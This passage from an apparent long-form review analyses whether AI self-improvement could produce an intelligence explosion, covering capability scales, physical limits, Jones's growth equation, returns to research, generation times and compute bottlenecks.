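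### What would change their minds

Some of the thesis is very hard to refute. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find it almost tautological, since it amounts to the claim that AI has its effects when people deploy it and that people can influence its deployment. They add that an impressive new model should not make anyone doubt it. But their original essay includes predictions that could be used to test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, and the two about forecasting and persuasion could clearly turn out to be wrong.

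In a footnote to the guide, they also write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. The condition in the keynote is more demanding, since the framework holds until some discontinuity, perhaps from self-improvement, makes AI's effects look very different from those of past technologies. An AI system that built its successor in a laboratory would therefore not be enough to overturn the framework unless the world outside also began to change much faster.

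The most practical test of this view is how quickly people adopt AI for important work. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call the adoption rate of new applications a key metric and say that, as of early 2025, there were no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where regulation didn't prevent it. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system that would detect when agents become capable enough to transform a field. They say this would make their claims about other barriers much harder to defend. If agents became capable of nearly all legal work, for example, and law firms reorganised around them within two years, it would be hard to argue that adaptation takes decades.

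## What "orders of magnitude more capable" means, and how much room there is above human ability

The AI Futures Project's jumbo jet example shows that one thing can be plainly larger than another even if nobody has defined size exactly. But "many orders of magnitude more capable" is a claim about how large the difference is, which a ranking doesn't measure. If we know only that Anna finished a race ahead of Ben, we can't tell whether she won by a second or by an hour.

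*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies this point to AI. People already disagree about what intelligence is, but Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks far fewer people have noticed a further problem. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, it would still be unclear what numbers to give them.

### Two scales for one game

Ord uses chess as an example. In the model behind chess ratings, every player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is a logarithmic measure of that strength, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten.

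Suppose a chess program gains 400 points every ten years.

| Years of development | Elo rating | Odds of beating the original version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 |
| 30 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 |

A chess program's rating rises in a straight line while its odds of winning rise exponentially. Ord complains that papers describe progress in computer chess as linear when they could just as well have called it exponential.

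The odds give "a thousand times better at chess" an exact but narrow meaning. They don't imply that the program sees a thousand times as far ahead. The original version already wins practically every game against a beginner, so thirty years of improvement would barely improve its results against one. How much a lead matters depends on the opponent and the task, which neither scale takes into account.

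Chalmers's proportionality thesis has the same problem, since it can be true on one scale and false on another. But Ord shows that if a quantity goes to infinity at a finite date, its logarithm goes to infinity on the same date, so that conclusion holds on both scales.

An intelligence explosion in the practical sense doesn't depend on the scale either. We can establish that five years of progress took six months without giving the resulting system's intelligence a number. We only have to know that human researchers would have needed five years to build the same system. The problem affects the disruption claim more because that claim uses such a number to describe the system.

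### What two common measures count

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes one of the most widely used measures of AI capability. It times skilled people on a set of computer tasks and then works out a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon is based on the person's working time, not on how long the model can work.

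How large an improvement in capability looks depends on the measure, even though hours seem like a natural scale, since four hours is twice two. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. If an AI system improves from one mistake every ten hours to one every thousand, its time between failures rises a hundredfold, but its share of hours without a mistake rises only from about 90% to 99.9%. The same improvement raises its chance of completing a hundred-hour job without a mistake from practically nothing to about 90%.

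If the system stopped making mistakes, the time between failures would be infinite, but this would only mean that 100% of hours passed without a mistake. Ord argues that an infinite METR horizon would likewise mean only that a system was perfectly reliable, over any length of time, on the kinds of task in the test. The system might still be uncreative or bad at learning on the job, and other systems might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

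The horizon also depends on the success rate required. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a consultant's blog post, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 has a horizon of 18.8 hours at a 50% success rate but only 2.6 hours at 80%. The 18.8-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond METR's tests, whose longest tasks take people 16 hours. METR could add longer tasks, but the measure would fail once a system became clearly superhuman, because a task that no human can complete has no length in human hours.

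Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index because models tend to reach the top of any one benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) within one to three years. The index combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch compares their difficulty using the results of models that have taken several of them, and a model gets a higher score for doing better on harder ones. The best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year.

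Epoch calls an index value "an abstract number", and how much a few points change a model's score depends on the test. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, with an index value of about 139, solved 8% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. GPT-5 mini, three points higher on the index, solved 19%. On a test that was easy for both models, three points might have made no visible difference.

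The consultant's post also finds that Anthropic's internal version of the index matches the logarithm of METR's time horizon almost perfectly. The scores were read off a chart, so the evidence is rough, but it suggests that AI has the same two scales as chess. Steady gains in index points correspond to repeated doublings of the time horizon.

### What a million times more effective compute would buy

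Cunningham and colleagues connect the index to effective compute. In Epoch's data, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. A tenfold increase is 2.3 such steps, or about 15 points. A millionfold increase is six tenfold increases, or about 90 points.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. On this conversion, the 16-point gain is equivalent to about twelve times the effective compute, and the one-point gain to only 17% more. A million times the effective compute would equal five or six gains as large as the one from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, or a little over six years of progress at 14 points a year.

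How many times more capable one model is than another depends entirely on how one defines capability. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the exponential of the index, so ten times the effective compute makes a model about three million times as capable. If capability were the index itself, the same improvement might take a model from 150 to 165, a gain of 10%. The 10% is no more meaningful than the three million, since nobody has shown that zero on the index means zero ability. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius does not mean zero heat. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not depend on how capability is scaled, but the meaning of "orders of magnitude more capable" does.

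The progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 gives a better idea of what a millionfold increase can do. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, not counting later refinements. When asked which system of the body the words "gas exchange", "diaphragm" and "inhale" belong to, GPT-2 produced bad definitions, while GPT-4 correctly named the respiratory system. The difference in ability was clearly very large, though nobody has a convincing number for it.

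The next millionfold increase might bring more or less than the last one. A model 90 points above today's best would be far beyond any existing test, so the conversion is a long extrapolation. It also depends on better methods being interchangeable with more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence against this. On one estimate, methods for the main stage of training have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Over six years, those rates would compound to gains of about 240-fold and elevenfold. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on having huge numbers of chips. If so, AI researchers working only on software would gain less than the conversion suggests.

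The gains could also be very uneven. Ord notes that much recent progress comes from training models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. He doubts that current methods would succeed where there is no clear way to score an answer, even with unlimited effective compute. With that much compute, a system might be able to prove any provable theorem but still give mediocre advice about whether to go to war.

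### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019, Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, proposed a definition of intelligence that avoids part of the scale problem. As Ord describes it, intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently, so it means capability per unit of input. The inputs can include training data, computing power and prior knowledge.

The teenager in the AI Futures Project's example and a self-driving car might get the same score on a driving test. By Chollet's definition, the teenager is far more intelligent, at least as far as driving goes, because the car needed much more practice.

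This definition makes orders of magnitude easier to interpret. If one system needs a thousandth as much practice as another to reach the same standard, it is a thousand times as efficient, and the comparison doesn't require a unit of ability. The definition also separates the two parts of effective compute, because better methods can make a system more intelligent in Chollet's sense, while buying ten times as many chips only adds input.

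Some of the original difficulty remains. If a system learns from very few examples by doing a vast amount of calculation, someone has to decide whether efficiency with data or with compute matters more. Ord adds that we would have to agree on how much weight to give each skill.

The definition is less useful for judging disruption. Patients have little reason to care how many operations it took to train a good robot surgeon. Even if an AI learns very inefficiently, its owner can make a million copies of it once it is trained. Learning efficiency would matter most where there is little to learn from, such as the first weeks of a new epidemic or a new kind of war. An AI that needed a million examples would be of little use there, however capable it was elsewhere.

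### How far the limits are

Humans still seem to learn much more efficiently than language models, by a factor of 100,000 according to a very rough estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse. The estimate is based on a human brain performing perhaps 10²⁴ elementary calculations by adulthood, while training a future model with human abilities might take 10²⁹.

Both numbers are estimates. The 10²⁹ calculations are a projection, made well before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, for a hypothetical "GPT-6" that was assumed to match a human. The figure for the brain is at least as uncertain, since nobody knows how to count a brain's calculations. If the brain's true number were a thousand times higher, the gap would shrink from a factor of 100,000 to a factor of 100. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which gave every child a brain ready to learn some things very quickly. Chollet would count that readiness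 as part of the input.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, uses this figure as its starting point. It estimates how much each of the three feedback loops could raise effective compute, beginning with an AI that has roughly human abilities.

| Source of improvement | Room in this loop alone | Total so far | Basis of the estimate |
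|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 orders of magnitude | 12 | Five to match human learning, plus four to ten beyond it |
| Chip technology | About 6 | 18 | The least energy that ordinary computing can use |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | About 5 | 23 | A larger share of electricity for AI, and far more solar power |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's energy | About 9 more | 32 | Solar power stations in space |

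The software estimate matters most for a rapid rise, because better software needs no new factories, but it is also the most speculative. Forethought argues that learning could be far more efficient than it is in humans, because people spend only a small part of their lives studying, and brains have to satisfy biological constraints and evolved through a blind search. These are good reasons to expect some room above human ability, but they give much weaker support for four to ten orders of magnitude.

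The chip estimate has a firmer basis. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and today's chips use roughly three million times more energy per calculation than this minimum allows. Only about two of the six orders of magnitude are available with present kinds of chip, however, so the rest would require a different technology. (Computing that never erases information could in principle go further still.)

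Forethought supposes that chip production could grow until AI chips use as much as 30% of the world's electricity, up from at most 0.3%, a hundredfold increase. It also supposes that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by another 3,000. Growth on this scale would take an industrial transformation, so it would be of little use to a company hoping to improve its software within days.

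Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, convert the estimates into jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each of which took about a thousand times more effective compute. Better software would allow about four more such jumps, better chip technology two, and more chip production between two and five. Four jumps, or twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute, is a lot of room, but it doesn't mean that AI would become a trillion times more intelligent.

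### Speed and copies

Some of the room above human ability comes from working faster and for more hours, without thinking any better. A full-time worker works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. An AI with exactly the abilities of a good engineer, running without breaks at ten times human speed, would do more than forty years of that engineer's work in one year.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a developer with twice the compute for running models can let each one reason for twice as long, instead of running twice as many. People can solve many problems in a month that they can't solve in an hour.

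Copying also makes the 100,000-fold gap in learning efficiency matter less. On those figures, training the model takes as much calculation as 100,000 human upbringings, but the company only has to do it once, while every child has to start from the beginning. If the company runs a million copies, the training works out to a tenth as much calculation per copy as one human upbringing.

But copies are not a perfect substitute for better thinking. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move after four very strong players made suggestions. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to argue that better AI researchers could be worth far more than additional ones. They also note that the best human researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers, although their brains differ only modestly in size.

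The chess game supports the point better than the comparison of researchers. That comparison uses citations as one measure of productivity, but citations also depend on luck and fame. A famous scientist's paper may get a hundred times the citations without being a hundred times better. Still, in some fields a modest improvement in thinking might be more useful than a very large number of copies. If so, counting copies would underestimate how capable AI could become.

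### Where an explosion might stop

Physical limits are a long way off, but an intelligence explosion could stop well before reaching them. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, several of which are unrelated to physics.

The process might stall early because the AI that starts it has a weakness. For example, a system could be very good at making programs run faster but bad at inventing new ways to learn. It could perfect the methods it was given and then run out of improvements, even if a human with a new idea could have improved it further.

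Training data might also run out. Written records leave out much of what people know, either because it is hard to put into words or because it depends on the situation. For example, an apprentice potter learns how wet clay should be by touching it. Even a very intelligent AI could lack such knowledge in many fields, and someone would have to collect new data to supply it, which can go no faster than the physical processes involved.

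Two other ceilings come from the technologies that developers have chosen. The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best possible program running on the same chips, and the best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best hardware that physics allows. To get past either ceiling, a self-improving system would need to find a replacement for neural networks or silicon, which is a different sort of task from improving them.

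Even with perfect programs and chips, intelligence might be limited by matter and energy. Our sun is one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and reaching the others would be slow. The highest limit is on what intelligence itself can do. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn facts, and there would be things it couldn't predict.

Ord criticises discussions that tacitly assume an explosion would stop only at this last ceiling and therefore treat a superintelligence as omniscient or perfectly rational. A system that stopped at a lower ceiling might be vastly better than any human at most things and still make serious mistakes. Explosions that started from different systems might also end at different levels, so a company that started second could end up with the more capable system.

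A ceiling on progress can be temporary. In one scenario in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down, and progress later speeds up again as AI improves chips and builds them. Three orders of magnitude would be a quarter of the room that Forethought estimates for software, but a jump that size would be like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The pace may also have a limit, since Ord thinks each round of improvement will always take some minimum time.

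### Measuring the distance

The most direct test is to check whether each tenfold increase in effective compute keeps adding the same number of points. Cunningham and colleagues report that the relationship has been close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude of training compute, but there is little information about the compute used for models released since 2024. They want AI companies to publish it, including the compute used after the main stage of training. They also want estimates of algorithmic efficiency for models of different sizes, which would help show how much software improvements can achieve without more chips.

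If the gain from a tenfold increase fell from fifteen points to ten, and then to five, that would suggest a ceiling. But the index can also flatten because the questions have become too easy. To tell the difference, researchers need tests that can measure abilities beyond those of the people who wrote them. Chess already has such a test. No human can beat the best programs, but the programs can play one another, so Elo ratings still measure the differences between them. Contests between AI systems in forecasting, or in attacking and defending computer networks, could measure more important skills in the same way.

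To measure Chollet's kind of intelligence, researchers could give people and AI systems the same unfamiliar problems and compare how much practice each needs. The third version of ARC already does something like this in small artificial environments. The results would be more informative if the tasks were closer to real work, such as learning an unfamiliar laboratory technique, and if researchers reported computing power used as well as the number of attempts.

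None of these measurements could show how far the progress will go. In the simplest model of growth towards a ceiling, which Ord writes as dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, capability A grows exponentially at first and levels off at K. When A is half of K, growth is half as fast as it would be without a ceiling, which is easy to see. When A is 1% of K, growth is only 1% slower, and no existing measure of AI capability is precise enough to detect that.

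## Under what conditions self-improvement speeds up

Two opposing effects determine how fast AI approaches its ceiling, wherever that is. Each improvement gives the next round of research more or better AI researchers, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to find. The standard way to compare the two is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how technology grows across an economy.

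### Jones's equation

Applied to AI, the equation gives the rate at which algorithmic efficiency, A, improves:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort, which Ord calls the "stepping-on-toes effect". If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.8, doubling them makes progress only 1.74 times as fast, because some try the same things or spend time coordinating.

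The parameter β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of fixed size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. For any β above 0, the team's percentage growth rate keeps falling, and at 0.6 it falls by about a third each time efficiency doubles. Jones thought technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because better technology had supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

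AI could supply the extra researchers much more directly. Suppose AI systems can do all the research as well as people can, and a company has a fixed amount of computing power, C. If its methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With computing power fixed, whether growth speeds up depends on the exponent of A, which is 1 + λ − β. If the exponent is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as AI gets more efficient. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when λ/β is above 1.

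The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If the number of human researchers doubles at regular intervals, efficiency settles into steady growth at the rate where the extra researchers just offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times each time the workforce doubles. Economists can therefore estimate the ratio from human research, before AI takes it over.

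Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different quantities. Ord's r is the exponent, 1 + λ − β. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), r is the returns to research. Each is above 1 exactly when the other is, but their values can differ widely. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.2, for example, the exponent is 1.6 and the returns are 4.

### A worked example

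If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, the returns are about 1.33. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles, which makes research 1.74 times as fast. But ideas are now harder to find, which divides the percentage growth rate by 1.52. Growth is therefore 1.15 times as fast as before, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last.

If efficiency first doubles in 4 months and each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, the second takes about 3.5 months and the third about 3. The infinite series of doublings takes a total of 4 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 31 months. That is the model's asymptote, when efficiency would become infinite.

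If we swap the two values, ideas get harder to find too quickly for extra researchers to compensate, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The table compares these two cases with the one in between. In all three, the first doubling takes 4 months.

| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.6 | λ = β | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | 1.33 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
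| Time to 32 times the efficiency | 15 months | 20 months | 27 months |
| Time to about 1,000 times | 23 months | 40 months | Nearly 7 years |
| Time to about a million times | 29 months | Nearly 7 years | Nearly 34 years |
| Asymptote | 31 months | None | None |

At first, the three cases are not very different. Even when progress is slowing down, efficiency rises 32-fold in just over two years.

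The returns to research, λ/β, determine whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.3, the returns are again 1.33, but each doubling takes 0.93 of the time of the last, and the asymptote moves from 31 months to about five years. An estimate of the ratio alone is therefore not enough to predict when an explosion would happen.

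The model is also narrower than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. A stands for efficiency, so as it grows, the number of AI researchers increases but their intelligence does not. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also use their research to make more intelligent successors. He thinks nobody has properly modelled that possibility yet.

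### How large the returns are

Returns above 1 are not unusual in computing. Bloom and colleagues' figures for Moore's law imply returns of about 5, even though ideas in that field clearly got harder to find. The returns to AI software are less certain.

The most relevant historical data that Eth and Davidson cite are for image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this progress with the growing number of people publishing research in the field, and its central estimate of the returns was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Similar estimates for related fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that test whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

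Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. Adding gains made after training to those from better training methods might double the estimate, and counting new abilities, which efficiency leaves out, might double it again. Their best guess for the returns today is therefore roughly 1 to 4. They reduce this range to about 0.5 to 2 for research with a fixed stock of chips, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly.

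The adjustments shaped this final range at least as much as the data did. The data are also flawed, since counting authors may be a poor way to measure research effort, and the image-recognition data cover the cost of training models, whereas the argument about more AI researchers depends on the cost of running them. Because the range extends well to both sides of 1, we can't conclude from it whether self-improvement would speed up. Eth and Davidson hesitantly give a probability of 30% to 60% that it would, if computing power stayed fixed and nobody intervened.

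The returns will also change over time. Eth and Davidson infer that self-improvement is more likely to accelerate if AI takes over research soon, while many improvements remain to be found.

Progress can be extremely fast even with returns below 1. In one of their examples, the returns are 0.9 and the first doubling after full automation takes three days. Each later doubling takes about 8% longer, but about 30 still occur in the first year, which is equivalent to some five years of progress at the 2025 pace. The second year brings about a year and a half of progress at that pace, and the third about one.

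Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate the size of such a burst in a follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They guess there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The years are measured at recent rates of total progress, which include the contribution of more chips.

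### Improvement comes in rounds

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if AI researchers became more efficient the moment one of them had an idea. But first they have to test the idea, build it into a new system and put that system to work. In August 2026 Ord showed that these delays strongly affect whether growth can be singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. He calls the length of one round of the loop the generation time.

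If every round of self-improvement takes at least a month, no more than 31 rounds can finish in 31 months. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total after 31 months is also finite, however fast the gains grow from one round to the next.

Dividing the worked example into four-month rounds shows the effect. The first round doubles efficiency, and each later round adds an amount proportional to A^1.2, as in the original equation. After 32 months, efficiency is about 5,000 times its starting level, whereas the continuous version has already reached infinity. Efficiency still grows faster than exponentially, since the first round multiplied it by 2 and the eighth by 5, but it never becomes infinite.

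Singular growth requires infinitely many rounds of self-improvement to fit into a finite time. Solomonoff's example of AI researchers who design their own processors meets this condition. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + ... = 4 years.

The total time can stay finite even if the rounds don't halve each time. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with noticing that it would be enough for the second generation of machines to be four times as fast as the first, the third nine times as fast, the fourth sixteen times, and so on. If the first round takes two years, all the rounds together then take about 3.3 years. If the second generation were only twice as fast as the first, the third three times and the fourth four times, and so on, the rounds would still get shorter,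 but their total length would grow without limit.

Ord turns this into a theorem. Growth is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the generation times shrink too slowly, growth isn't singular even if each generation improves the system by far more than the last. Adding the same amount each generation is enough if the times shrink fast enough.

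### A floor on generation time

Generation times probably can't fall to zero. Ord notes that AI can improve a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops would probably run out of improvements soon, because there is a limit to how much a better scaffold can help the same model.

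Eth and Davidson suggest a way to shorten the slower loop of training new models. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each took nine tenths as long, they would fit into 20 months.

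This is a good argument that today's training times would not stop an explosion. It doesn't show that training times could keep shrinking forever, and Eth and Davidson don't claim that they could. Shortening training would also leave the company less efficiency to use for making its models more capable, so a loop with returns only slightly above 1 might stop accelerating.

If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, growth eventually becomes exponential. Suppose no round in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. Instead of becoming infinite after four years, computing speed then grows about 4,000-fold a year until it approaches some ceiling and levels off.

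Ord finds a similar sequence plausible for AI as a whole. Growth would start at the pace of human research and speed up as AI shortens each round. It would then become exponential at a much faster pace set by machines, before levelling off. The middle period could take AI very far beyond its starting point without growth ever becoming singular.

The disruption claim depends more on the minimum time a round of improvement takes than on whether growth would become infinite in finite time without that minimum. If each round doubled efficiency and rounds could shrink to a week but no further, society would face almost the same problem as in Solomonoff's original story. If the minimum were a year, efficiency would double more slowly than it does now.

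### Why nobody can observe singular growth

Growth rates can keep rising without producing singular growth, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time, though the simplest models don't allow this. Suppose an AI company found that its systems' capability, on some agreed measure, grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Ord points out that if the pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. This is faster than any exponential, but capability would still be finite on every date.

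Even a much longer record would not settle whether a loop can produce singular growth. Suppose the length of round n is 1/n months in one loop and 1/n^1.01 months in another. Only the second can produce singular growth, but after a hundred rounds the lengths still differ by less than 5%, which nobody could reliably detect with current measures of AI progress.

Whether growth becomes singular depends on the whole future of the process. A fast period can end, and later acceleration can make up for a slow one. Without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, we can't use returns measured over a limited range to infer what happens far beyond it. Returns above 1 are still evidence for an explosion, but Ord would also look at how the returns are changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

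A company could still recognise an intelligence explosion in the practical sense, because that depends on how much progress has already happened.

### When more researchers share the same chips

So far, computing power in the model has only been used to run AI researchers, but these researchers also need it to test their ideas. The more easily research labour can replace computing power in experiments, the less serious this compute bottleneck is.

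Economists measure how easily companies can substitute computing power for researchers with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers' wages double relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using four times as much computing power per researcher, σ is 2. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power, companies can't change the mix and σ is 0.

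The table shows how total research effort changes when labour grows but the computing power for experiments doesn't, assuming both inputs are equally important at the start. The last column gives Whitfill and Wu's (2025) condition for acceleration, from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, rewritten with λ and β.

| σ | Effort with twice the labour | With 10 times | With a million times | Progress speeds up without limit if |
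|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.33 times | 1.8 times | Just under 2 times | Ideas get easier to find (β below 0) |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | 1,000 times | Half of λ is greater than β |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 4.3 times | About 250,000 times | λ is greater than β |

If σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements. Research effort then has a maximum, however many AI researchers a company can run, so the loop eventually slows down unless ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, since a fixed team of human researchers could then have produced an explosion alone. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the condition is the same as in the model without a bottleneck. In the worked example, where λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, a σ of 1 would turn acceleration into a slowdown.

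Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, that would suggest the two inputs are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu found this at first, estimating σ at 2.58. But the largest models also grew enormously over the period, and a researcher may need to test an idea on a model close to that size to learn whether it works. In an alternative version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The price of each experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.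 In this version, adding researchers would be almost useless without more experiments.

The same data therefore support an explosion or rule it out, depending on which experiments matter. The first version uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer.

The evidence for the second version is especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their estimate badly wrong. The fraction came from a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power that year on final training runs, and 90%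 on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Whitfill and Wu need only the ratio to stay constant, but there is little reason to think it did when estimates for one company in one year differ so much.

The first estimate of σ is also less secure than it looks, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. A value below 1 makes labour and computing power complements, which rules out endless acceleration, but the practical difference may be small. With σ at 0.89 and the two inputs equally important at first, unlimited labour could still raise research effort about 300-fold before computing power stopped it from rising further.

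### Cheaper and better experiments

Eth and Davidson give several replies to the compute objection. As software becomes more efficient, each experiment needs less computing power. If a company could train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop, every researcher could run experiments of that size. AI researchers could also put far more effort into each experiment, checking it for bugs beforehand and stopping it as soon as the result is clear. They could concentrate on scaffolds and other improvements that need few large experiments.

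The reply that experiments will need less compute works only if experiments can stay the same size. It fails in Whitfill and Wu's alternative version. More efficient methods reduce the compute needed to test an old model, but the company also uses them to train a more capable one, and an experiment near that new frontier takes as large a share of the company's chips as before. Eth and Davidson accept in a footnote that small experiments might become less informative as the best systems improve.

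Their best answer is that researchers can sometimes predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This helps, but a fixed thousandfold advantage only improves the starting point. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at such predictions, so that their experiments needed an ever smaller fraction of the computing power used in the largest training runs.

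Eth and Davidson also point out that with a fixed stock of chips, returns to research could diminish faster than the historical data suggest. When companies kept buying more chips, researchers could look for methods that worked only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. With a fixed stock, they would have no new scale to explore, so returns could diminish faster even if every researcher had enough computing power for experiments.

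Whitfill and his colleague Anson Ho argued in a 2025 article that the debate needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. That would be expensive, but the company could use AI labour instead of hiring people. An even cheaper option would be to ask its managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

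Doubling labour might not be enough to distinguish between values of σ. In the table above, it raises research effort by 33% if σ is ½ and by 46% if σ is 2, and in a real company that gap could easily be lost among differences between teams and projects. With a hundred times the labour, effort would not quite double if σ is ½ and would rise about 30-fold if σ is 2. An experiment with AI researchers could test a change that large, which is a better reason to use them than their lower cost. The experiment would also have to include ideas for the largest models, because the disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough for those.

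### The condition for the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine these considerations in a condition that doesn't depend on a particular form of Jones's equation. It uses elasticities, which measure how many percent one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. (The elasticity of substitution is a more specialised measure, about the mix of two inputs.) If R is total research effort and Q is AI capability, progress in algorithmic efficiency accelerates without outside help when:

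returns to research × ε(R, Q) × ε(Q, A) > 1

Here ε(Q, A) is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and ε(R, Q) is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. The returns to research are the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. If the product of the three is above 1, a 1% improvement in efficiency leads to a further improvement of more than 1% after one trip around the loop. The acceleration then sustains itself without added human labour or computing power.

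In the simple model based on Jones's equation, the returns are λ/β, and efficiency turns one for one into AI labour. If labour is the only input to research, the other two factors multiply to 1, so the condition is again that λ/β is above 1. If experiments and labour are equally important and σ is 1, a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by only 0.5%. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the product is 1.33 × ½, or about 0.67, so progress slows down.

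This form shows where each bottleneck acts. A shortage of computing power for experiments reduces how much research effort grows as capability rises. So does a lack of what researchers call taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, because people would still have to supply it for the AI systems. A shortage of training data reduces how much capability improves with better algorithms. Strong factors can make up for a weak one, but if any factor falls to nearly zero, the loop stops accelerating however strong the others are.

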